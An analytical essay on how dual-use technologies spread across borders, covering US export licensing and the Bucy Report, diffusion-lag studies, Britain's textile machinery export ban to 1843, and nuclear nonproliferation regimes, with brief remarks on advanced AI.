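# Commercial Sale and Export Licensing: How Dual-Use Technologies Spread Between Countries, and What the Record Implies for Advanced AI

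## How technologies cross borders and how governments try to slow them

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A lathe can shape parts for tractors or torpedoes, and a computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a warhead. Most dual-use technologies reach other countries through ordinary trade, but governments decide export by export who may have some of them. Many have spread in both ways at once, with older models sold openly while governments controlled exports of the newest ones.

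Three terms are easy to confuse. A commercial sale is a transfer to any buyer who pays, without case-by-case government permission. An export licence is a government's permission for one particular export. A production licence is a contract in which one firm allows another to make its product, usually with designs and training included. A Polish factory that wanted to build an advanced American machine in the 1970s would have needed a production licence from the American firm and an export licence from the US government for the drawings.

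### How officials decide a licence application

A licensing system starts from a control list, which sets out the items that need an export licence. Officials often define these items by a performance threshold, so that, for example, only computers above a certain speed need a licence. In the United States, the executive branch has long decided what goes on the list. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace this to the Export Control Act of 1949, in which Congress accepted that controls would have to continue in peacetime. The Act let officials choose which products and technical data to control, and largely exempted their decisions from public comment and court review.

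The clearest account of how an application moved through this system is *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. People usually call it the Bucy Report, after J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments who chaired the panel that wrote it.

The exporter first checked whether its product was on the control list. If it was, the exporter applied to the Department of Commerce for a license and stated how the buyer planned to use the product. Applications to export weapons went to the State Department instead. Commerce officials then compared the product's specifications and stated use with its possible military significance. For complex products, they consulted other agencies, particularly the Defense Department.

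From 1969 Congress also wanted licensing officials to weigh foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers outside the control offered a comparable product. If a Swedish firm will deliver an equivalent lathe a month later, refusing the license loses an American firm the order and delays the buyer by a month. For goods on the list that Western allies shared through CoCom, their coordinating committee, an approval could also require the allies to agree to an exception.

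Officials could refuse a licence, approve it, or approve it with conditions. The conditions aimed to prevent diversion, in which a legally exported item passes to a buyer or use that the licence did not permit. For small and medium-sized computers, they required only an occasional visit from the seller's representative. For large ones, the seller might have to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the buyer used the machine. The Defense Science Board panel considered these conditions weak because they relied on sellers to report violations by customers they wanted to keep. The United States also claimed authority over re-export to third countries, but the panel believed it did little to enforce this except in large or conspicuous cases.

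More than 200 export license applications arrived each day. About a tenth concerned communist countries, and officials settled only 35% of those within three weeks. Congress had introduced a 90-day limit for some reviews in 1974, which suggests how long the others could take. The panel's main complaint was that officials seemed to give the sale of a finished product the same scrutiny as a contract to teach a foreign factory how to make it.

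### Four stages of spread

A country can "have" a technology in at least four senses. It may be able to use the technology (access), own it (possession), be able to make it (production), or get military or economic results from it (effective use).

In satellite imagery, a government has access if it buys pictures from a foreign company that runs a satellite, and possession if it has bought a satellite of its own. Production requires engineers and factories that can build another one. Effective use requires analysts who can recognise an armoured column in a picture, and a chain of command that can get their report to a commander before the column moves on.

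A country at a later stage does not necessarily get more use from the technology. An army that subscribes to foreign satellite images and has good analysts may learn more than an army that owns a satellite but has nobody to interpret its images. The stages also differ in what a supplier can take back. A foreign company can cancel a subscription at short notice, but it cannot recall a satellite it has sold, let alone undo the training of engineers who learned to build one.

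The benefit of importing a technology therefore depends largely on the buyer's absorptive capacity, its ability to understand, use, copy and improve what it obtains. Two countries can import the same machine in the same year and have very different technical capabilities a decade later.

### The shape of the curve

Economists have usually described the spread of a technology among its possible users with an S-shaped curve. As Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the practice goes back to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

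S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

S(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The speed r determines how steeply adoption rises. Long before the midpoint, the denominator is very large and the share is close to zero. At the midpoint, the denominator equals two. Long afterwards, it approaches one and the share levels off at K.

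An invented example shows the difference between a late start and slow growth. Suppose that in each of three countries 80% of factories will eventually install a certain machine, so K is 80. The leader has r = 0.4 and reaches its midpoint in year 10. The late starter follows the same curve 15 years later. The slow grower starts at the same time as the leader but has r = 0.16, so its adoption at first rises by about 17% a year, compared with about 49% for the leader.

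| Year | Leader | Late starter | Slow grower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 15 | 70.5% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| 25 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 35 | 80.0% | 78.6% | 66.6% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 78.6% |

In year 25 the two lagging countries are at the same level, so someone who looked only at that year might think they had the same problem. Ten years later the late starter has nearly reached its ceiling, but the slow grower has not. A country with a lower ceiling, such as K = 40, would settle at half the leader's level however early it started.

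An embargo that held for fifteen years and then collapsed could produce the late starter's column. A policy of allowing machines to be exported without spare parts or instructors might produce something closer to the slow grower's column, but poverty or a shortage of mechanics might do the same even without export controls. The relevant measure of a control is the attributable delay, the part of a delay that would not have occurred without the control. If a buyer needed fifteen years to get a machine working and would have needed twelve anyway, the control accounts for three. The twelve-year figure can only be an estimate, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the control.

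Another weakness of the logistic curve is that it counts adopters but ignores how heavily they use the technology, so a firm with one computer counts the same as a firm with a thousand. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured the amount of use as well and found that technologies do not spread along a logistic path.

### How long technologies have taken to arrive

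For most technologies, nobody recorded which firms adopted them and when, but national statistics do record quantities, such as tons of shipping or numbers of cars. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) develops a method for estimating arrival dates from such figures and applies it to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that the average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, is 45 years.

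Their method relies on the bend in each country's curve. They treat a technology as a stream of improved versions. While a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a great deal and use climbs steeply; once it has many, one more makes little difference. Without its adjustments for national income, the equation in Comin and Hobijn's working paper of 2008, which has the same title, comes down to this:

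ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

The left side is the logarithm of the quantity in use, t is the current year and T is the year of arrival. The constant a reflects how much the country uses, b is a steady long-run trend, and c is the strength of the early surge. Only the last term is curved. Its slope is c/(t − T), which is c/10 ten years after arrival and c/50 after fifty years, so a country whose use is still rising steeply probably began using the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn estimate b and c from American data, which they consider the most reliable, and then find the values of a and T that best fit the data for each of the other countries.

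The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn estimate that merchant ships with engines arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Japan had more tonnage than Argentina, but its curve was steeper, so they date its adoption later. With this method, they can distinguish a country that started late and bought heavily from one that started early and bought little.

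The 1959 date is an estimate inferred from the shape of a curve, not a record of when a steamer first docked at Lagos. Such estimates can be misleading. For example, the equation fits Japanese shipping badly because the Second World War destroyed nearly the whole fleet. Only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave usable results. Most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

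Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate late arrival from light use more carefully than earlier work did. They treat late arrival as a sideways shift of the adoption curve and light use after arrival as a downward shift. Across 25 technologies, they found that poor countries' arrival dates had moved closer to those of rich countries over two centuries, while the gap in how heavily they used the technologies had widened.

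Fink and colleagues extended this approach to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They estimate an average lag of 41 years and find that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. The estimates vary very widely around these averages, as a selection of them shows. The percentages are converted from their logarithmic averages.

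| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Intensity in developing economies (advanced = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

According to the paper's abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The decline is not in doubt, but the 15-year figure is puzzling because the paper's table contains only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The figure may describe something closer to all the technologies in the table invented since 1950, whose average lag, weighted by number of countries, is between 16 and 17 years. Only 57% of the country-technology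 pairs passed the tests for plausibility and precision, and for 2G networks only 23 of 110 did.

The 135% figure for 4G is also somewhat suspect, because the underlying data count everyone a 4G network covers, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. The figure is therefore much closer to a measure of access than of use. For personal computers and the internet, where the data come closer to counting machines and users, developing economies remain at or below about half the level of advanced economies.

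How long a technology takes to reach a country seems to depend more on the technology than on the country, which matters for any comparison of cases. In the WIPO data, differences between technologies account on their own for about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for about 28%.

These figures are all national averages, and none of them measures how soon a rival catches up. A government that restricts exports is usually concerned with one or two capable and determined adversaries, and an average over 139 countries, most of them neither rich nor hostile, is a poor guide to those. Individual countries can also adopt a technology much sooner than the average. Japan took up engine-driven ships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted oxygen steelmaking, a post-war process, five years sooner than other industrialised countries, according to Comin and Hobijn.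 This literature also counts a technology as having arrived once it is used inside the country. A country that imports every car on its roads therefore counts as having cars, whether or not it could build one or use one effectively in a war.

### Commercial demand and military adoption

Adoption capacity theory, developed by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, seeks to explain why some armed forces get results from a new technology and others do not. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) sets out the theory and applies it to AI. The theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational upheaval it takes to adopt. The financial cost depends mostly on the unit cost of the hardware, which tends to be lower where the technology has a commercial base. The upheaval is greatest when an innovation changes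 how a service sees its job or threatens the standing of the people who run it, as pilotless aircraft do in an air force led by fighter pilots.

The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's best example. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's best operator of battleships, used it to carry their spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Britain owned carriers and could build them, but it fell behind in using them effectively. Even after other navies had shown how to use carriers, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz makes a similar point about the railway, the rifle and the telegraph. Every European country could obtain them at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first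 to combine them effectively.

He also argues that technologies driven by commercial incentives generally spread much faster than those with only military purposes. Companies take profitable technologies abroad, and the prospect of profit draws imitators in other countries. For example, dense railway networks appeared around the world because merchants wanted to move goods quickly, so no army could keep a lasting advantage in railways. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian customers, and few countries have managed to build them.

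It is plausible that civilian demand speeds a technology's spread, but comparing railways with stealth aircraft is a poor way to establish it. Stealth is also expensive and complex, as Horowitz says, and the governments that have it guard it closely. Any of these could explain why it has stayed rare. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on technologies that had eager commercial buyers while governments were trying to decide who should have them, such as nuclear reactors, encryption software and communications satellites. If the hypothesis is right, civilian demand should have sped their spread despite government restrictions, and by more than differences in cost or difficulty can explain.

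Horowitz expected commercially driven AI to reach armed forces around the world quickly. But he acknowledged that the most important military applications might come from defence research, or that computing power might be too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries. In either case, the first adopters would keep their advantage for longer.

### Know-how and the channels that carry it

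The Bucy panel asked which kinds of business dealing transfer the ability to make something from one country to another. Its subcommittees looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (transistors and chips), mostly with communist buyers in mind. The Defense Science Board used their answers to rank 17 channels. The turnkey factory, which the supplier builds, equips and hands over ready to run, ranked first.

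| Rank | Channels, most effective first | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Turnkey factories; production licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with continuing contact | High in all four industries |
| 5–12 | Training in high-technology areas; processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; production licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Differs by industry, and generally falls down the list |
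| 13–17 | Production licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low in all four industries |

Production licences appear three times in the ranking, in second, ninth and thirteenth place. The amount of teaching that comes with a contract evidently matters much more than what the contract is called. A bare patent licence gives a firm the right to make something, and firms often sign one after working out the process themselves.

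Know-how separates the top of the table from the bottom. It is the practical knowledge of how to design and make a thing, much of it learned by doing and hard to write down. The panel described its transfer as a long conversation in which the receiving firm asks for specific information, tries it out, runs into new difficulties and asks again, usually for several years. A finished product doesn't provide this exchange, and the subcommittees found that reverse engineering, or taking products apart to study them, rarely revealed current methods of design and manufacture. An imported machine eventually wears out or becomes obsolete, but once a firm has learned those methods, no government can take them back, and the firm can build further advances on them.

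The panel thought teaching worked only if the receiver had a clear goal and money to pursue it, competent people who would do the work themselves, and suppliers of parts and instruments. It judged that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these.

The ranking rests on the judgement of experienced people, without measurements, and the panel itself called it "obviously arbitrary". The four subcommittees agreed closely, which is some reassurance. But most of their members came from companies with products to sell, such as General Electric, McDonnell Douglas and Texas Instruments, and the resulting advice to stop worrying about most product sales and concentrate on know-how was acceptable to such companies.

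The ranking also concerns only production. Product sales come fourteenth because they teach a buyer little about manufacture, but a buyer who only wants to use the product may get everything it needs from the sale. The panel recognized this and proposed that officials judge a product by what it enables its owner to do and give less weight to the buyer's promises. It also made an exception for what it called keystone equipment. If a factory has every machine for a production line except one, and the missing one is unique, selling that machine can matter enormously even if the seller provides no instruction.

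The Defense Science Board thought export controls had a limited ability to preserve a technological lead, because a laggard closes the gap even without direct help. The laggard makes its own improvements and picks up what is becoming common knowledge, while the leader has to find each step unaided. The board therefore advised officials to deny exports that would give the receiving country a revolutionary jump, and to be more willing to approve those that would bring only an incremental gain. It expected controls to work best on technologies that were changing fast.

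Congress endorsed the panel's main recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979, as Wallerstein and Snyder record, and called for a shift of attention from end products to know-how, keystone equipment and turnkey plants. This was hard to put into practice, because customs officers cannot inspect what an engineer knows. The panel had already worried about American consultants who helped to set up factories in communist countries, and about citizens of those countries who trained in American institutes and laboratories. Export law covered both if the technology was American, but the people involved might not know that, and the government might never hear of them.

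## Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and skilled workers, to 1843

British governments were trying to keep know-how from leaving the country some two centuries before the Bucy panel met. In the 1760s and 1770s, English inventors mechanised cotton spinning. James Hargreaves's jenny let one worker spin many threads at once by hand. Richard Arkwright's water frame drew out the fibres between rollers and ran on water power, and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined features of both. Parliament tried to keep these machines, and the people who could build them, in Britain, more to protect the trade in yarn and cloth than to protect any military advantage.

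### The Acts and the customs officers

Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, a study of how officials applied the ban, lists the statutes that concerned textiles. These were the main ones:

| Act | What Parliament prohibited |
|---|---|
| 1695 | Exporting stocking frames |
| 1718 | Recruiting skilled workers for foreign countries; artisans abroad who ignored an official warning to return could lose their property and their rights as subjects |
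| 1749 | Exporting tools for wool and silk; the fine for recruiting rose to £500 per worker, with a year in prison |
| 1774 | Exporting tools for cotton and linen |
| 1781 | Exporting machines, parts, models or plans for any of the four fibres |
| 1782 | Exporting calico-printing equipment or recruiting calico printers |

Jeremy dates the Acts by parliamentary session, and other historians often date the 1718 Act to 1719. Later Acts covered the metal trades, and a 1799 Act extended the penalties to anyone who recruited coal miners.

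Officials sometimes required emigrants to swear an oath before they sailed. Jeremy found few documented cases of artisans who lied under oath. One was Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When the American customs officers asked how he had left without swearing a false oath, he quoted a satirical poem to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it.

Machines were hardly easier to stop. In 1843 William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, explained to the House of Commons that Britain did not generally tax exports, so it had no officers to open every outgoing parcel (Hansard, the parliamentary record). Smugglers took machines apart and sent the pieces separately. If officers seized some pieces, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them after all.

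The French state recruited British workers throughout the eighteenth century. *On Early Technology Transfer*, an account by the European industrial heritage network ERIH, describes how John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, spent decades obtaining tools, samples and experienced workmen for the French government. Cookson (1994), in *The West Yorkshire Textile Engineering Industry, 1780-1850*, concludes that technology crossed the Channel without apparent hindrance while Britain and France were at war. She also cites evidence to Parliament about a flax-dressing machine whose owners chose in 1819 to keep it secret rather than patent it. Identical machines were on sale in France within six months.

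### Samuel Slater and William Cockerill

Slater had served more than six years as an apprentice in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Arkwright, and had learned to maintain the machines and manage a mill. In September 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York. He carried no drawings or models, which officers might have found.

Moses Brown, a merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, had meanwhile bought spinning frames from American builders and could not get them to work. Slater offered his services, reached nearby Pawtucket in January 1790 and decided that the frames were useless as they stood. He rebuilt the machinery from memory with a local woodworker and the Wilkinsons, a family of ironworkers. By late December they were spinning yarn in a small mill with 72 spindles.

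American machine building grew out of the same work, because Slater's partners had to make the machines themselves. The Wilkinsons later supplied other mills, and some of Slater's workers left to start their own mills. But cotton spinning spread slowly at first. In 1810 Albert Gallatin, the Secretary of the Treasury, reported that Americans had built only 15 cotton mills before 1808. By the end of 1809 there were 87. The main change in between was the American embargo of December 1807, which cut off much of the supply of British cloth.

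Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, went abroad in the 1790s and sought work in Russia and Sweden. In 1799 he agreed to build carding and spinning machines for wool manufacturers in Verviers, then in France and now in Belgium. He too brought his skill rather than machines, and his employers had working machinery within about two years. In 1807 he opened his own machine works in Liège, which sold to manufacturers elsewhere. His sons expanded the business and in 1817 founded the works at Seraing, which became one of the largest engineering firms in Europe.

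Cockerill took six or seven years to go from a working mill to a specialised machine-building firm. Both men taught local craftsmen by working alongside them. The Bucy panel later ranked this kind of long contact near the top of its list of technology transfer channels.

### Licences from 1825

In 1824 a Commons select committee recommended that Parliament stop restricting the emigration of artisans, and Parliament agreed almost at once. The ban on exporting textile machinery remained. When the committee considered machinery in 1825, it favoured treating machines like other goods, but because manufacturers were alarmed, it proposed that officials permit exports case by case in the meantime. William Huskisson, who then headed the Board of Trade, had doubted that this was wise. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in June 1825 that applications would inundate his officials and that many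 would be almost impossible to decide.

The Board of Trade nevertheless issued licences until 1843. It could approve any machine whose export seemed unlikely to harm British trade and manufactures. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the record of a February 1841 debate, describes how officials applied this test. Steam engines, mill-work and most tools needed no licence. The Board would license machines for preparing cotton, flax, silk and wool, but generally refused machines for later stages, including spinning.

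Huskisson had given the reasoning in 1826. He saw no harm in exporting bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material, but wanted to hold back modern machines whose value lay in their ingenuity. The distinction was sensible, but officials had little technical knowledge to help them apply it. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, had heard that they passed any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half in diameter, so ingenious machines got through if they were heavy enough.

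Cookson describes other oddities in the Board's records. In 1825 the Board let an agent send 500 power looms and other machinery to Egypt, although it refused such machines for continental Europe. In 1835 officials noted that they would in future refuse machines for preparing and spinning waste flax fibre, apparently after letting some go. In 1836 a Turkish minister took home ten models of cloth-making machinery. Exporters whose applications failed often tried again, hoping that the rules had changed or that the committee would be careless. Jeremy concludes that the policy became more contradictory over time and could not be enforced, despite the ingenuity of the people responsible for it.

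Legal exports grew quickly under this system. The official value of all machinery exports rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, and Europe's share rose from about a third to about two-thirds. These totals do not separate licensed machines from those that needed no licence, so they give only an upper limit on licensed exports. Joseph Brotherton, the MP for Salford, put legal exports at £500,000 in the year before repeal and guessed that smugglers had moved twice as much again.

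### Machine makers against manufacturers

In 1824 and 1825, textile manufacturers told the select committee that foreign orders would push up the price of machinery at home. They had some reason to worry, because new mills were standing empty while machine makers worked through about eighteen months' demand. They also pointed out that Scottish spinners had bought their first machines from Lancashire and soon learned to make their own, and they expected continental firms, with their cheaper labour, to do the same.

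The machine makers did little to organise against the ban while they had plenty of orders. Cookson identifies the slump of 1825–26 as the turning point. According to Hansard, Manchester machine makers petitioned Parliament in May 1826, saying they had foreign orders worth £20,000 that they could not legally fill. Their workmen were short of work, and foreigners were in the town hiring them to build the same machines abroad.

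By 1841 the machine makers had a stronger case against the ban. Smugglers charged an average premium of 25% to get the machinery for a whole cotton mill out of the country, according to a pamphlet by the makers' committee. One exporter had shipped 500 spiral cutters, which trim the surface of woollen cloth, by declaring them as chaff cutters for farms. Another, refused a licence, told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave within 24 hours anyway.

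The ban looked absurd because tools could be exported freely, and "tools" included enormous lathes and planing machines that could make other machines. Tennent compared this to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. The ban also meant that a British inventor with a foreign patent could not ship his machine to customers abroad, so he had to open a factory there or sell the rights to a foreigner and explain how to build it.

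Some manufacturers, particularly in flax, still objected. The committee also discussed allowing exports to one country at a time in return for lower tariffs. According to The Spectator, a witness replied that Britain must prohibit exports to every country or permit them to every country, since the first country allowed to buy could supply all the others. Charles Hindley, the MP for Ashton, argued in 1843 that the government could have enforced the ban by making manufacturers register every machine they built. Nobody had tried this, so the failure of customs searches does not prove that every control would have failed.

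The committee voted six to five for complete repeal over a vaguer proposal to change the law. It was less divided than this suggests, because only one member supported a motion against immediate and unconditional repeal. In 1842 the government began licensing cotton and woollen machinery more freely, but excluded flax machinery.

Gladstone based much of his case for repeal on a calculation that the ban barely raised foreign manufacturers' costs. They paid 20–30% more than British manufacturers for machines of equal quality. After repeal they would still pay about 10% for carriage and 10–15% in import duty, so he estimated that they would save only 5–10% of the price of a machine. Opponents of export had themselves estimated that machinery accounted for at most 5% of the value of the finished goods. On these figures, the ban added at most 0.25–0.5% to a foreign competitor's costs.

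Gladstone was arguing for a bill, and other figures supported his case less well. Tennent reported that a new linen mill in Ghent had cost about £8 per spindle, against £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. Part of the difference arose because the Ghent buildings had room for 15,000 spindles and held only 10,000, but the Belgian mill was still more expensive after a generous allowance for the empty space. Parliament repealed the ban in August 1843 through a clause in a customs bill, mainly because few members still thought it was worth enforcing or could be enforced.

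### How much delay the ban caused

Arkwright's first mill opened in 1771. Mills of his type were working in France by the mid-1780s and in Rhode Island in 1790, while machine spinning took hold in Belgium only around 1800. The lag in all three countries was far shorter than the 117-year average for mechanical spindles in the WIPO data. All three faced the same British law, so the law alone cannot explain why Belgium started about fifteen years after France.

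Some of the delay would have happened anyway. Arkwright's patents restricted his competitors even inside Britain until the courts overturned them in 1785. The War of Independence disrupted American trade until 1783, and Britain and France were at war for most of 1793 to 1815. New machines also took a long time to work properly. Cookson notes that Yorkshire manufacturers needed forty years to apply Edmund Cartwright's power loom effectively to worsted, a smooth woollen cloth, even though the export ban did not restrict them.

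Americans had been trying to build Arkwright's machines since about 1786. If they could have ordered a set from Lancashire with a mechanic to install it, they might have had a working mill roughly three or four years before Slater's. The ban probably had less effect on the amount of spinning in the United States, since Americans built few mills in the seventeen years after Slater showed them how. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* gives a similarly mixed explanation for the Philadelphia region, attributing the timing to markets and technical constraints as well as official efforts.

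France is the clearest case of a country that had the machines and made little use of them. Holker's family had brought over a jenny by 1771, but around 1790 France had only about 900 jennies, against some 20,000 in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that French spinners earned so little that a jenny saved less in wages than it cost. Other economists dispute his calculations, but a shortage of jennies to copy cannot explain the gap, because a carpenter could build one. High American wages made machinery more attractive, though the United States had fewer mechanics to build it.

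By the 1830s the ban did more to raise the price of machines abroad than to delay their arrival. Foreign manufacturers could get nearly any machine, but the higher price encouraged local firms to build their own. Belgian makers exported machinery worth £69,000 in 1834 and £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. The best evidence for this effect dates from after Britain relaxed the rules for cotton machinery but not for flax. Manufacturers in Zurich gave up making cotton machines because they could not compete with Lancashire, and said they would order flax machines from France and Belgium unless Leeds could supply them legally. This account came from Leeds machine makers, who wanted the ban repealed. But Belgian machine makers, who had the opposite interest, also complained that British exports were displacing them.

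In its last two decades, the ban therefore probably sped up production abroad while making possession more expensive. It hardly affected access because, as Gladstone pointed out, foreign weavers could legally buy yarn made on British machines and use it to compete with British cloth.

Using the machines well took much more than obtaining them. When Tennent visited a new machine works in Hamburg in 1840, its director, workmen, tools and coal were all English. In Berlin he saw a technical institute with models of every complex textile machine in use in Britain, and found that continental workshops were beginning to manage without English mechanics. British manufacturers kept a lead partly because they worked so close to the people who built their machines. No export ban applied between Leeds and Ireland, yet Peter Fairbairn, a leading Leeds machine maker, said that important improvements were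 in production in Leeds months before Irish flax spinners had heard of them.

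## Nuclear technology: promoted for power, restricted for weapons

In 1945 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, whereas foreigners were already copying the machines that Britain had tried to hold back. The United States at first kept its nuclear technology almost entirely secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing most nuclear information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union nevertheless tested a weapon in 1949, and Britain did so in 1952.

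Secrecy also stood in the way of nuclear electricity. A 1946 US government report concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful nuclear power needed the same industry and technology (Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Enrichment and reprocessing plants cause most of the difficulty. Enrichment plants make fuel for most power reactors, and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used fuel, but both can also make the explosive material for a bomb. This material is usually the hardest part of a bomb to get, so export officials worry more about these plants than about reactors.

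### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers share their technology for peaceful purposes. Under this policy, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists, published a great deal of previously secret research, and supplied research reactors and fuel. It did not share weapon designs or enrichment technology.

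The policy was also meant to give Washington some control. Miller quotes a 1957 National Security Council report predicting that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounts meant to reveal any diversion to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded the same year to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody misused it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agency can inspect and report but cannot impose penalties, which are up to the UN Security Council.

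Early suppliers asked for little in return. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India had to promise to use them peacefully but did not have to accept inspections. It used plutonium from the reactor in the device it exploded in May 1974, and maintained that a "peaceful" explosion kept the promise. In the 1960s the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it (Fuhrmann 2008, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, doctoral thesis). Iran used that reactor for covert plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992, according to a later article by Fuhrmann for the Council on Foreign Relations.

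### The treaty and the suppliers' group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned these arrangements into a general bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

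The NPT's right to peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing. A member can therefore legally build much of what it would need for a bomb, and it can leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea received Soviet help for a civilian programme, joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Suppliers also did not reliably reward countries for joining. Fuhrmann found that states that had legally committed to forgo nuclear weapons were less likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive it. He attributes this to suppliers using nuclear deals to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies.

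India had never joined the NPT, and its 1974 test led the main exporters to set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines ask members to export only under IAEA safeguards and a promise of peaceful use, and to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The issue was urgent because France and West Germany were offering such plants to several countries. According to Miller, American pressure in the 1970s stopped or restricted proposed transfers to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had described the transfers as civilian.

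The table shows how the boundary moved.

| Policy | What it let through | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| US secrecy, 1946–1953 | Almost nothing | Nearly all nuclear technology, even from allies |
| Atoms for Peace, from 1953 | Training, research, reactors, fuel | Weapon designs and enrichment technology |
| NPT, from 1970 | All civilian technology, under inspection | Weapons, for all but five states |
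| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from the mid-1970s | Reactors and fuel, under inspection | Most sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| The group's stricter rule, from 1992 | The same, for states that accept inspection everywhere | Most nuclear exports to other non-nuclear-weapon states |

The group cannot compel its members, who have to write its decisions into their own export rules, which can take years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings* (2014), a US regulation, adopted changes that the group had agreed to as much as nine years earlier. Members also disagree about how much to forbid. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked them to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have it, but they did not reach consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). In 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 rule at the United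 States' request, although the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test.

### Whether civilian help leads to weapons programmes

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that even seemingly harmless civilian nuclear help, such as training scientists, makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread. A civilian programme gives a country experts and equipment, and a leader who later feels threatened may be tempted to use them to build weapons. His data cover more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000.

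His thesis explains the method. Fuhrmann added up the agreements that entitled each country to nuclear materials, technology or knowledge, then used a Cox model to estimate how this total affected the chance of starting a weapons programme. The model can be reduced to this:

h(t) = h₀(t) × 1.11ⁿ

Here h(t) is the hazard, roughly the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in year t if it has not done so already. The baseline h₀(t) is the hazard for an otherwise similar country with no agreements, and n is the number of agreements. The full model also accounts for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. The 1.11 means each additional agreement raises the hazard by 11%.

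Argentina had 15 nuclear cooperation agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year its weapons programme began according to one of Fuhrmann's sources. Fuhrmann says the eight additional agreements raised Argentina's hazard of starting a programme by 88%, which is eight times the 11% increase for one agreement. But effects in a Cox model multiply, and 1.11 to the power of eight is about 2.3, so the increase should be about 130%.

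The same arithmetic gives absurd results for countries with many agreements. Japan had 122 by 2000, which would make its hazard of starting a weapons programme more than 300,000 times that of a similar country with none, yet it never started one. The 11% may be a fair average for countries with few agreements, but it cannot hold for every number of agreements.

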